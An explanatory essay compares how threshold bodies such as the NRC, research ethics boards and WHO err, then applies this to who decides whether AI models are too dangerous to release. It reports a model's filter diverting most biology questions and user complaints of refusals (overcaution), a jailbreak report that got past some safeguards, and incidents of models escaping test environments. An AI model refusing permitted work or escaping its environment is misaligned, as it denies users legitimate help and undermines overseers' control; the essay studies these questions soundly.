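Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the FDA, which may be unusual. Three other bodies make a useful comparison because they differ in who notices their mistakes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the companies it delays know exactly what they are losing. Research ethics boards decide whether studies on people may begin, and the patients who lose from a delay rarely hear about it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declares international health emergencies, and countries that stand to lose trade and travelers object immediately.

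### Reactors

One agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and made the NRC responsible only for regulation. If the NRC licenses an unsafe reactor, people who live nearby may fall ill or lose their homes. If it blocks a safe one, customers may pay more for electricity and a coal or gas plant may go on polluting the air, but nobody with asthma could trace their illness to the NRC's decision.

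Critics claim that the NRC gets credit only for preventing accidents. Its old mission statement gives them some support, because it mentioned health, safety, security and the environment but not electricity. The law also requires "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which is a fixed standard rather than a comparison of harm with benefit. The safety decision therefore left out *B*, the loss from holding back something good in the earlier formula. Even an official who had no fear of blame could ignore lost benefits by doing the job as Congress had defined it.

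President Trump adopted the complaint in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He accused the NRC of guarding Americans against "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the drawbacks of doing so. According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. It has authorized fewer since then, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. Trump also objected that the NRC charges applicants by the hour and so earns more from a slow review. That motive has more to do with who pays for the review, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model, than with blame.

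Murphy (2026) notes in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that approvals took several years. They were also expensive. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for the NRC. The NRC's technical review then took about three and a half years.

But regulatory approval does not ensure that a reactor gets built. In November 2023, ten months after the NRC certified NuScale's design, the company and its customers in Utah cancelled the first plant. The expected price of its power had risen by more than half, and too few towns had signed up to buy it. In South Carolina, the owners of two licensed reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. According to the order's own figures, companies never finished most of the reactors the NRC authorized after 1978.

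The slump also began very soon after the NRC was created. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the second half of the 1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing was expensive. The Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979, and cheap natural gas later made new reactors harder to justify. Critics can fairly reply that regulation was one reason reactors cost so much, because the NRC sometimes demanded changes to plants already half built. This makes the effects of cost and regulation hard to separate.

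Part of the dispute is about facts rather than caution. The NRC's radiation rules assume that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Suppose 1,000 millisieverts gives one person in 20 a fatal cancer. If harm is proportional to dose, 1 millisievert gives one person in 20,000 a fatal cancer, so 50 of every million people who received that dose would die. If such small doses are harmless, none would. In his order, Trump calls the assumption unscientific and tells the NRC to reconsider it. An official who expects the 50 deaths will look over-cautious to one who expects none, even if both weigh harm and benefit in the same way.

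### A new mission for the NRC

Congress had already tried to change the agency's priorities. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Shortly before the Senate passed the bill, Axios's *What ADVANCE means for nuclear* (2024) described this requirement as perhaps the bill's biggest and most controversial change.

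The NRC's lawyers read it more narrowly. In *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024) concluded that Congress had changed how the agency should work but not what it must establish before licensing a reactor. An early draft of the provision made it part of the NRC's mission to "improve the general welfare", but Congress dropped those words. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, had suggested that the NRC count the damage to health and the climate when a fossil-fuel plant takes the place of a reactor. The lawyers thought this would exceed the agency's authority. Hanson, the NRC's chair at the time, agreed in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that the act had not expanded that authority.

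The mission statement that the NRC adopted in January 2025 still starts with public health and safety, but the agency now protects them "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Trump's order goes further and directs the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing decisions. An executive order can't override a statute, so if the lawyers were right, the NRC may review a reactor faster because of those benefits but can't approve one that fails the safety standard.

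The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and limited the fees it can collect if it takes longer. The agency has become faster. In September 2026 it finished a 14-month review and let the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, build a small reactor at Clinch River, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). In November it kept to an 18-month schedule for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas.

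Neither company has started building. The Tennessee Valley Authority has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating over who will share the cost. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The permits cover only construction, so the NRC will have to review each plant again before it can run.

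### Is the faster NRC less safe?

Opponents think the changes weaken both safety and independence. Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, accused Trump of having "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly by making it send proposed rules to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this, saying the agency still made its own decisions and would take longer than 18 months if safety required it.

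A second worry concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose independent experts examine reactor designs for the NRC. Trump ordered the agency to shrink the committee to the legal minimum. In July 2026 Democrats objected to a bill that would limit its reviews (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026). In November the NRC announced a rule that confines the committee to novel designs and other issues that matter for safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman supported the rule.

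Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, complained in a letter of 18 September that too many changes were happening at once, counting 27 separate rulemakings (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They were especially concerned about a plan to stop requiring plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", and asked how the agency would notice if safety got worse.

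That is hard to answer because serious accidents are so rare. If each of about 95 American reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the country could expect roughly one a century. If looser rules doubled the risk, it could expect one about every 50 years, and a decade without an accident would prove almost nothing. A nuclear regulator could therefore be somewhat too lax for a generation before anyone knew, contrary to Friedman's assumption that everyone notices a regulator's permissive errors.

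The overhaul is unfinished. Trump wanted the final rules by 23 November 2026, but Nieh said in September that the work would continue well into 2027. The NRC has completed a rule on contested hearings, which often took years. It now aims to finish most of them in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The changes to radiation limits were still a proposal when Murray and Kaptur wrote.

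The NRC probably tended to be too restrictive, since it used to take years over reviews that it now finishes in 14 to 18 months. But it may have used some of that extra time for useful scrutiny, and the decline of nuclear power is weak evidence of how large the bias was.

### Research ethics boards

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board, usually at a university or hospital, must approve most medical research on people before it starts. If a volunteer is hurt in a study, the victim is easy to identify. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all government-funded research on people there. Patients who die because a study finished late don't know that a board contributed to the delay. Researchers do know, but they may be reluctant to complain because they will need the same board's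 approval for their next study.

In 2011 the physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider proposed a way to count those patients. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and streptokinase that recruited about 17,200 heart-attack patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Patients who got both drugs were 42% less likely to die of heart or blood-vessel disease within five weeks. British doctors could get consent just by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited 6,000 people and the much larger United States only 400.

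Whitney and Schneider multiplied four numbers:

- **Patients.** About 760,000 Americans went to hospital with heart attacks in 1987, and 31% would have been suitable for the treatment. That is 19,633 a month.
- **Benefit.** The treatment reduced the risk of death by about 5.6 percentage points.
- **Delay.** American hospitals recruited 12 patients a month and British ones 177. If the Americans had matched the British, the trial would have finished eight months sooner.
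- **Uptake.** Hardly any American cardiologists used such drugs for heart attacks before the trial, and 76% of suitable patients got them by 1998, a rise of about 75 points.

The result was 6,538 American lives. The rounded figures give about 6,600, but a benefit of 5.55 points gives exactly 6,538. The length of the delay is much less certain than such a precise figure suggests. One of the trial's leaders estimated a delay of six months, which would mean about 4,900 deaths. If Americans had joined the trial at the British rate per head, it would have finished 20 months sooner, and the total would be over 16,000.

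The Competitive Enterprise Institute's estimate for streptokinase, which blames the FDA, covers some of the same patients, so nobody should add the two together.

Hunter (2015) makes three main objections in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*. The first is that doctors ought to get informed consent whether or not a board requires it. The American consent form may have been too long, but some of the delay came from this ethical duty rather than regulation. This is a serious problem for the ISIS-2 example, in which none of the eight months was spent waiting for a board to decide.

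Hunter also points out that ISIS-2 was unusually successful, and that delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider accept this. Their method counts only successful trials, so it can give a fair total if applied to every trial in a year, but not if ISIS-2 is treated as typical.

His third objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so boards hardly reduce the amount of research. This is less convincing, because the wait still delays results. If every trial waits two months for approval, a researcher who finishes one trial a year will still finish one a year, but each result will reach patients two months later. In New South Wales, Australia, the average wait was 77 days in 2012, although the researchers had the application for 32 of those days.

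Others object on principle. *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not Be Dilluted* (2011), published in the magazine First Things, argues that protecting volunteers has always come before speed since the Nuremberg Code, the rules for research drawn up after the Nazi medical experiments. In the earlier model, this means giving harm to a volunteer more weight than harm to a future patient. The case for extra weight is stronger here than in drug approval, because volunteers take risks partly for other people's benefit. But the weight would have to be very large to justify the boards if they cause thousands of deaths and prevent only a few.

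Nobody knows whether other approval and warning bodies err in the same direction. Hunter admits that the evidence for the boards' benefits is weak. His best evidence comes from letters in which the boards explain their decisions, and most of the harms they prevented were minor. In a review of Whitney's later book, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the stricter rules of recent decades prevent fewer than ten deaths per decade and cause tens of thousands. Whitney doesn't blame the board members, who he says are responding to pressure from lawyers, regulators, politicians and journalists.

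Those totals are guesses, and the burden may fall mostly on one kind of study. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, concluded that review was likely to be burdensome only when several local boards had to approve the same study. They also found that no national system collected the evidence needed to judge the boards. The boards probably err towards restriction, as we would expect from Friedman's argument, but by how much is unknown.

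### Emergency declarations

WHO is the closest match to a threshold body. In 2005, its member states defined an international emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak meets that definition, with advice from an expert committee. The decision is too restrictive if it raises a false alarm, which can hurt a country's trade and tourism, and too permissive if WHO fails to declare an emergency while an epidemic spreads.

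In April 2009 WHO declared an emergency over a new H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, and in June it declared a pandemic. Governments ordered huge quantities of vaccine, but the disease was milder than many had feared and much of it went unused. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. An investigation in the *British Medical Journal* found that some of the scientists behind WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies.

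An outside committee that reviewed the response for WHO reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that companies had influenced the decisions. It criticized WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for having no clear measure of how severe a pandemic was. The lack of a severity measure explains much of the dispute. The agreed description of an emergency concerned the spread of disease between countries and did not require a high death rate, so WHO was right to say that H1N1 met it. WHO's critics wanted a different threshold. The disease was not trivial, since researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

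Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake. Guinea and Liberia identified Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after about 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO had asked to review its response, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. Ashish Jha, who worked on a separate review and directed Harvard's Global Health Institute, called the delay the "most egregious failure", according to The Week's *Ebola crisis*.

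The delay had many possible causes. In its first report, in May 2015, the WHO panel still couldn't explain why warnings between May and July 2014 hadn't led to an adequate response (quoted in Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). IBTimes UK reported that the panel was looking into "political, cultural, organisational and financial factors".

Declaring an emergency also had a downside. CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws* reports that nearly a quarter of countries broke the international rules during the epidemic by imposing travel bans and similar measures. Such bans "frighten people out of declaring", as an article in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ put it, and make it harder to get doctors and supplies into the affected countries.

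Even an official who weighed every loss correctly would therefore want to be surer before declaring an emergency. With *H* at 100, increasing the loss from a false alarm from 5 to 20 raises the decision threshold from 4.8% to 16.7%. The higher threshold could justify some hesitation in spring 2014, but hardly in July, when Ebola was killing people in three countries.

The panel suggested an intermediate alert that WHO could issue earlier and at less cost. Joanne Liu, head of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which had been treating Ebola patients, supported the idea. Without it, she told CMAJ, "we're always going to wait for the catastrophe to happen". WHO said its members would discuss the proposal.

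### Did swine flu delay the Ebola declaration?

Criticism over H1N1 may have made WHO too slow over Ebola. Margaret Chan, the director-general, made both decisions and had good reason to remember the criticism of 2010. If it did slow WHO, blame for a false alarm pushed officials towards silence, which is the reverse of what Friedman described at the FDA.

The direct evidence points to other worries. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails and documents in which WHO officials feared that declaring an emergency over Ebola could anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also cut staff and money for emergencies after the financial crisis. It was still willing to declare some emergencies, and declared one over polio in May 2014, three months before the Ebola declaration.

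The criticism over H1N1 may still have made officials more sensitive to those worries. That is a plausible guess, but governments' objections in 2014 are enough to explain the delay.

### Complaints and defaults

| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Research ethics boards | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a permissive error | People near a reactor | Volunteers in studies | People in the path of an epidemic |
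| Who suffers from a restrictive error | Electricity customers, people breathing polluted air | Future patients | Countries that lose trade and travel |
| Who complains about restriction | Reactor companies, and lately Congress and the president | Researchers | Governments of affected countries |
| What happens if the body does nothing | The reactor stays unbuilt | The study doesn't start | No alarm |
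| Likely direction of error | Restrictive, but under pressure to change | Restrictive, by an unknown amount | Permissive over Ebola |

Differences in who complains explain much of this pattern. People harmed by an ethics board's delay don't complain, and the boards seem to err in ways that hurt them. The governments that would have lost from an Ebola declaration objected before WHO decided, when most of the people the delay would harm had not yet caught the disease. The NRC's case shows that victims don't have to complain themselves if others push for change. Few of the victims, such as people with asthma, have written to Congress about reactor licenses, but the agency's rules began to change within a couple of years once companies and politicians wanted more nuclear power.

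Omission bias could explain the pattern just as well, because it favors whatever happens by default. It would produce restrictive errors at the NRC and the ethics boards and permissive ones at WHO, regardless of who complained. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be a warning body whose false alarms hurt nobody powerful. If it still warned too late, the default would probably matter more than the complaints.

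## Who now decides when an AI model is too dangerous to release, and what have they done?

The companies that build AI models usually decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to release, and no independent body can yet stop them from releasing one that is. But in June 2026 the US government stepped in twice, forcing one company to withdraw two models and persuading another to delay a release.

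Many of these decisions rely on danger thresholds. A developer or a government sets the thresholds in advance, along with the safeguards or limits that apply if a model crosses one.

### Developers judge their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires stronger protections against misuse and theft for any model that could seriously help people with basic technical training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, although it had not established that the model had crossed that threshold. It had ruled out the danger for earlier models but could not do so for this one, and it decided that the doubt justified using them. The protections had little effect on users, because Anthropic expected to block questions on only a narrow range of topics.

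Anthropic's caution over Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, inconvenienced users much more. The company's tests showed that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. An automatic filter passed them to a less capable model, even when a user only wanted help understanding a lab result.

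In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85% in its tests. So Anthropic had decided that Fable could answer most of the questions the filter diverted at launch. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic admitted that professional biologists still couldn't use Fable for their research.

Most of the diversions were restrictive errors, but that doesn't show Anthropic was over-cautious. Suppose that helping one attacker is 10,000 times as bad as diverting one honest question. The filter should then divert any question whose chance of coming from an attacker is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. That includes a question with a 1-in-1,000 chance, even though 999 of every 1,000 such questions are honest. Anthropic also says that waiting for a better filter would have delayed Fable for everyone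 by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defense, but Anthropic is judging its own product.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be lenient, but it still blocked the questions. Another developer might not block them, and any developer can rewrite its own thresholds.

### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the administration. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations.

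An executive order of 2 June gave national security agencies a role in deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to release. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies were to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for government review. Fortune (2026) reported that they could give the government such a model up to 30 days before release. The review covers models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the government's briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined either term. If that is right, developers can't tell from the rules whether their models meet the threshold for review.

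The UK's AI Security Institute does similar testing and examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. It belongs to a government department and can't stop a release.

### The European panel

The European Union's scientific panel is the closest thing to an independent threshold body. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says it appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the legal test for a model with "systemic risk", the law lets them send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

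An alert needs at least a simple majority vote, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The AI Office then has two weeks to process a complete alert and must decide whether to act, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It can also close the matter. The panel therefore can't bind a developer, but the Commission can, including by imposing fines or removing a model from the European market.

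There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, panel members had helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped from their test environments, and were still deciding what to work on first.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until August 2026, when the Commission would gain its full investigative powers. But it appointed the experts only after ten of those twelve months had passed, so the lack of alerts in that time is no evidence of how cautious they are.

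### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

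The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The auditors' job is to assess whether a company's controls work, not whether a model is too dangerous. An auditor could find that a company follows its own rules perfectly without judging whether those rules are strict enough. Each company also hires its own auditor, much as European stent makers chose their own certifiers.

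| Who judges | Independent of developers? | Independent of politicians? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | No | Yes | Only their own |
| CAISI | Yes, but needs their cooperation | No | No, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, but needs their cooperation | No | No |
| EU scientific panel | Yes | Mostly, though the Commission appoints it | No, but the Commission can act on its alerts |
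| Accord auditors | Partly, since developers hire them | Yes | No |

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than nearly any human expert. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems, while Fable went on general sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) claims that the company's staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

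Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to other countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

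The administration cited national security. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, it feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, said the White House was reportedly worried about China's access in particular. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only orally.

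Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that the weakness was narrow and that rival models already on sale could do the same things. It said that if the government treated every company this way, nobody could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought it described work that defenders need to do. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, using the usual word for a trick that defeats a model's safeguards (Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Her opinion carries some weight because she doesn't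 work for Anthropic, although Anthropic showed her the report.

### What Anthropic changed

On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passed those to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

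Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In the proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it:

- gives an attacker abilities that existing tools don't
- works for many kinds of attack
- takes little effort to turn into a real attack
- is easy to find out about.

The jailbreak in Amazon's report would presumably score low on the first of these, since Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things. No such scale existed on 12 June, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

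*Fable’s Return and Fallout* mentions user complaints that, after its return, Fable handled fewer coding tasks and refused basic questions about biology. The coding restrictions followed from the dispute, but the government isn't solely to blame for the biology restrictions, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

Critics were more concerned about how the government had made its decision. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that outsiders did not know what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Cato has long criticized the FDA, but Londoño thought this process might be worse, because the FDA must act within a law passed by Congress, give technical reasons and allow appeals.

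Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might keep more models to themselves and tell the government less about possible weaknesses. If he is right, ad hoc withdrawals could leave officials knowing less about the next dangerous model.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request.

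RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with the request but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days, although no formal order required it to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have seen the request as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

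### Is this a licensing system?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee quickly drew the broader conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Londoño agreed, so the claim has support from more than one political side.

The order of 2 June, however, states that nothing in its section on AI models authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. The Commerce Department avoided this problem, at least for a while, by using export controls, which Congress had authorized for other purposes.

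Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens when a company refuses. OpenAI acted as though it needed permission, which makes the government an approval body in practice. But an AI company knows much less about the process than a company applying to the FDA, which knows that it must apply, roughly what evidence it needs and how long the agency should take. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in August and declined to publish it.

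Two interventions in one month show that the government can act as an approval body when it wants to, but not that every developer now needs its permission.

### Was the withdrawal an error?

Withdrawing Fable was a restrictive error if it did more harm than good. The harm is fairly clear, since customers lost the model for 19 days and businesses that relied on it had to find something else. The benefit depends on how much danger Fable added beyond that of the rival models already available. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, an attacker who lost Fable could have switched to one of them, and the order prevented almost nothing.

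Most of the evidence for that comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The company also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That makes the withdrawal look less necessary, but even very strong safeguards may be too weak for a model this capable. Officials may also have had intelligence about China that they could not publish, or feared that one weakness would lead to others. The Center for American Progress is very critical of the process but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

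The June order may also have been motivated by hostility to Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the June order was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the only motive, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

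In either case, politicians were responsible. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at will. When the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. An independent body would have had to find that the model had crossed a threshold, and no public threshold existed. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether such a body would raise too many false alarms.

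Even if Fable was harmless, one false alarm wouldn't show that officials were too cautious. Most of a body's alarms can be false even when it correctly weighs the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the harm of blocking a safe one. To judge the government's caution, an outsider would need to know how strong the evidence was in each case and how many other models officials had reviewed and let through, but the administration has published neither.

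## Would an independent AI threshold body say "dangerous" too often?

No independent body is known to have declared an AI model dangerous yet, so nobody can count how often such declarations are wrong. A prediction has to depend on what the body's officials would fear, who could punish them for an error, and how good their evidence would be. The worry is *over-triggering*, which means declaring thresholds crossed on weaker evidence than the losses from false alarms and missed dangers justify.

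### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might require AI models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Critics of the FDA quickly responded.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies Friedman's argument, including the invisible graveyard, to AI. It argues that delay would do even more harm there, because a late drug hurts people with one disease, while a late AI model could hold up medical research, hospital security and productivity at once. The essay adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and superseded within 10 to 15 months.

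The comparison of lifespans is a little unfair, because most of those 10 to 15 years are spent on research and trials, not the FDA's review. But even a six-month review, which is quick by the FDA's standards, would take up half the life of a model that lasts a year. The essay's history is less reliable, since it dates the approval of propranolol for angina to 1978, five years too late.

A threshold body would still have this problem, even though its job is narrower. Suppose a rule covers any model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. Officials would still have to decide whether to act when they are 5% sure or only when they are 50% sure, and if their only mission is safety, they have no reason to count what users lose.

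The body's officials would also know that they could be blamed for a missed danger. If a terrorist used a model they had cleared, investigators would find the conversations on the developer's computers and the officials' names on the decision. But no such record would show that a scientist might have found a cure with a model they had halted.

Londoño instead expects a licensing agency to punish companies that are out of political favor. That would be unfair to them, but it wouldn't be over-caution, because the agency might be lenient with everyone else.

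### What delay costs, on two views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made some of the largest claims about how much is lost by delaying advanced technology. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live around the stars in our group of galaxies. On his most conservative figures, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose at most about 1% of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

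Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive, and speed looks much more valuable. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure aging and raise the average time people have left from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, and the launch had a probability *p* of killing everyone, launching would raise life expectancy when

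(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97%.

Waiting is usually better than never launching. In Bostrom's model about one person in 40 dies each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best delay under his basic formula is zero when the risk starts at 5%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%.

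By the 2003 paper's standard, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The two standards differ by a factor of about 20 million, so the same pause could look absurdly cautious by one standard and reckless to end by the other. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

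It is also hard to work out from Bostrom's totals how much harm one mistaken finding would do. About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence really did end nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by an hour would mean about 7,000 more deaths. Halting one company's model for a month might cause that hour of delay, or none if its rivals carried on working. Officials would escape blame for any delay because nobody could measure it.

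Bostrom's advice leaves room for a threshold body. He favors building the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full release, because researchers learn most about a system's safety once they have the system itself. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse a later, more necessary one. It could also become permanent if officials said "not today" each time the launch date arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent that, but he worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

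### The people who want the model

Friedman's official hears from injured patients but hardly ever from patients who missed out on treatment. An AI official would hear from developers, who showed in May 2026 how much influence they could have.

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May but called off the signing hours before the ceremony. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his adviser David Sacks since the previous evening. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay, and according to Semafor OpenAI supported the order, so the developers were divided.

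The order they were arguing about could not have stopped any release. The leaked draft made testing voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). It provided for access to the most advanced models for 90 days before launch. The order Trump signed in June provided for 30, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The objections apparently helped weaken the rule before it delayed anything.

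Pressure also comes from the other side. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that much of Trump's base favors regulating AI. But few voters will follow a technical finding about one model, while the company that built the model will read the finding in full.

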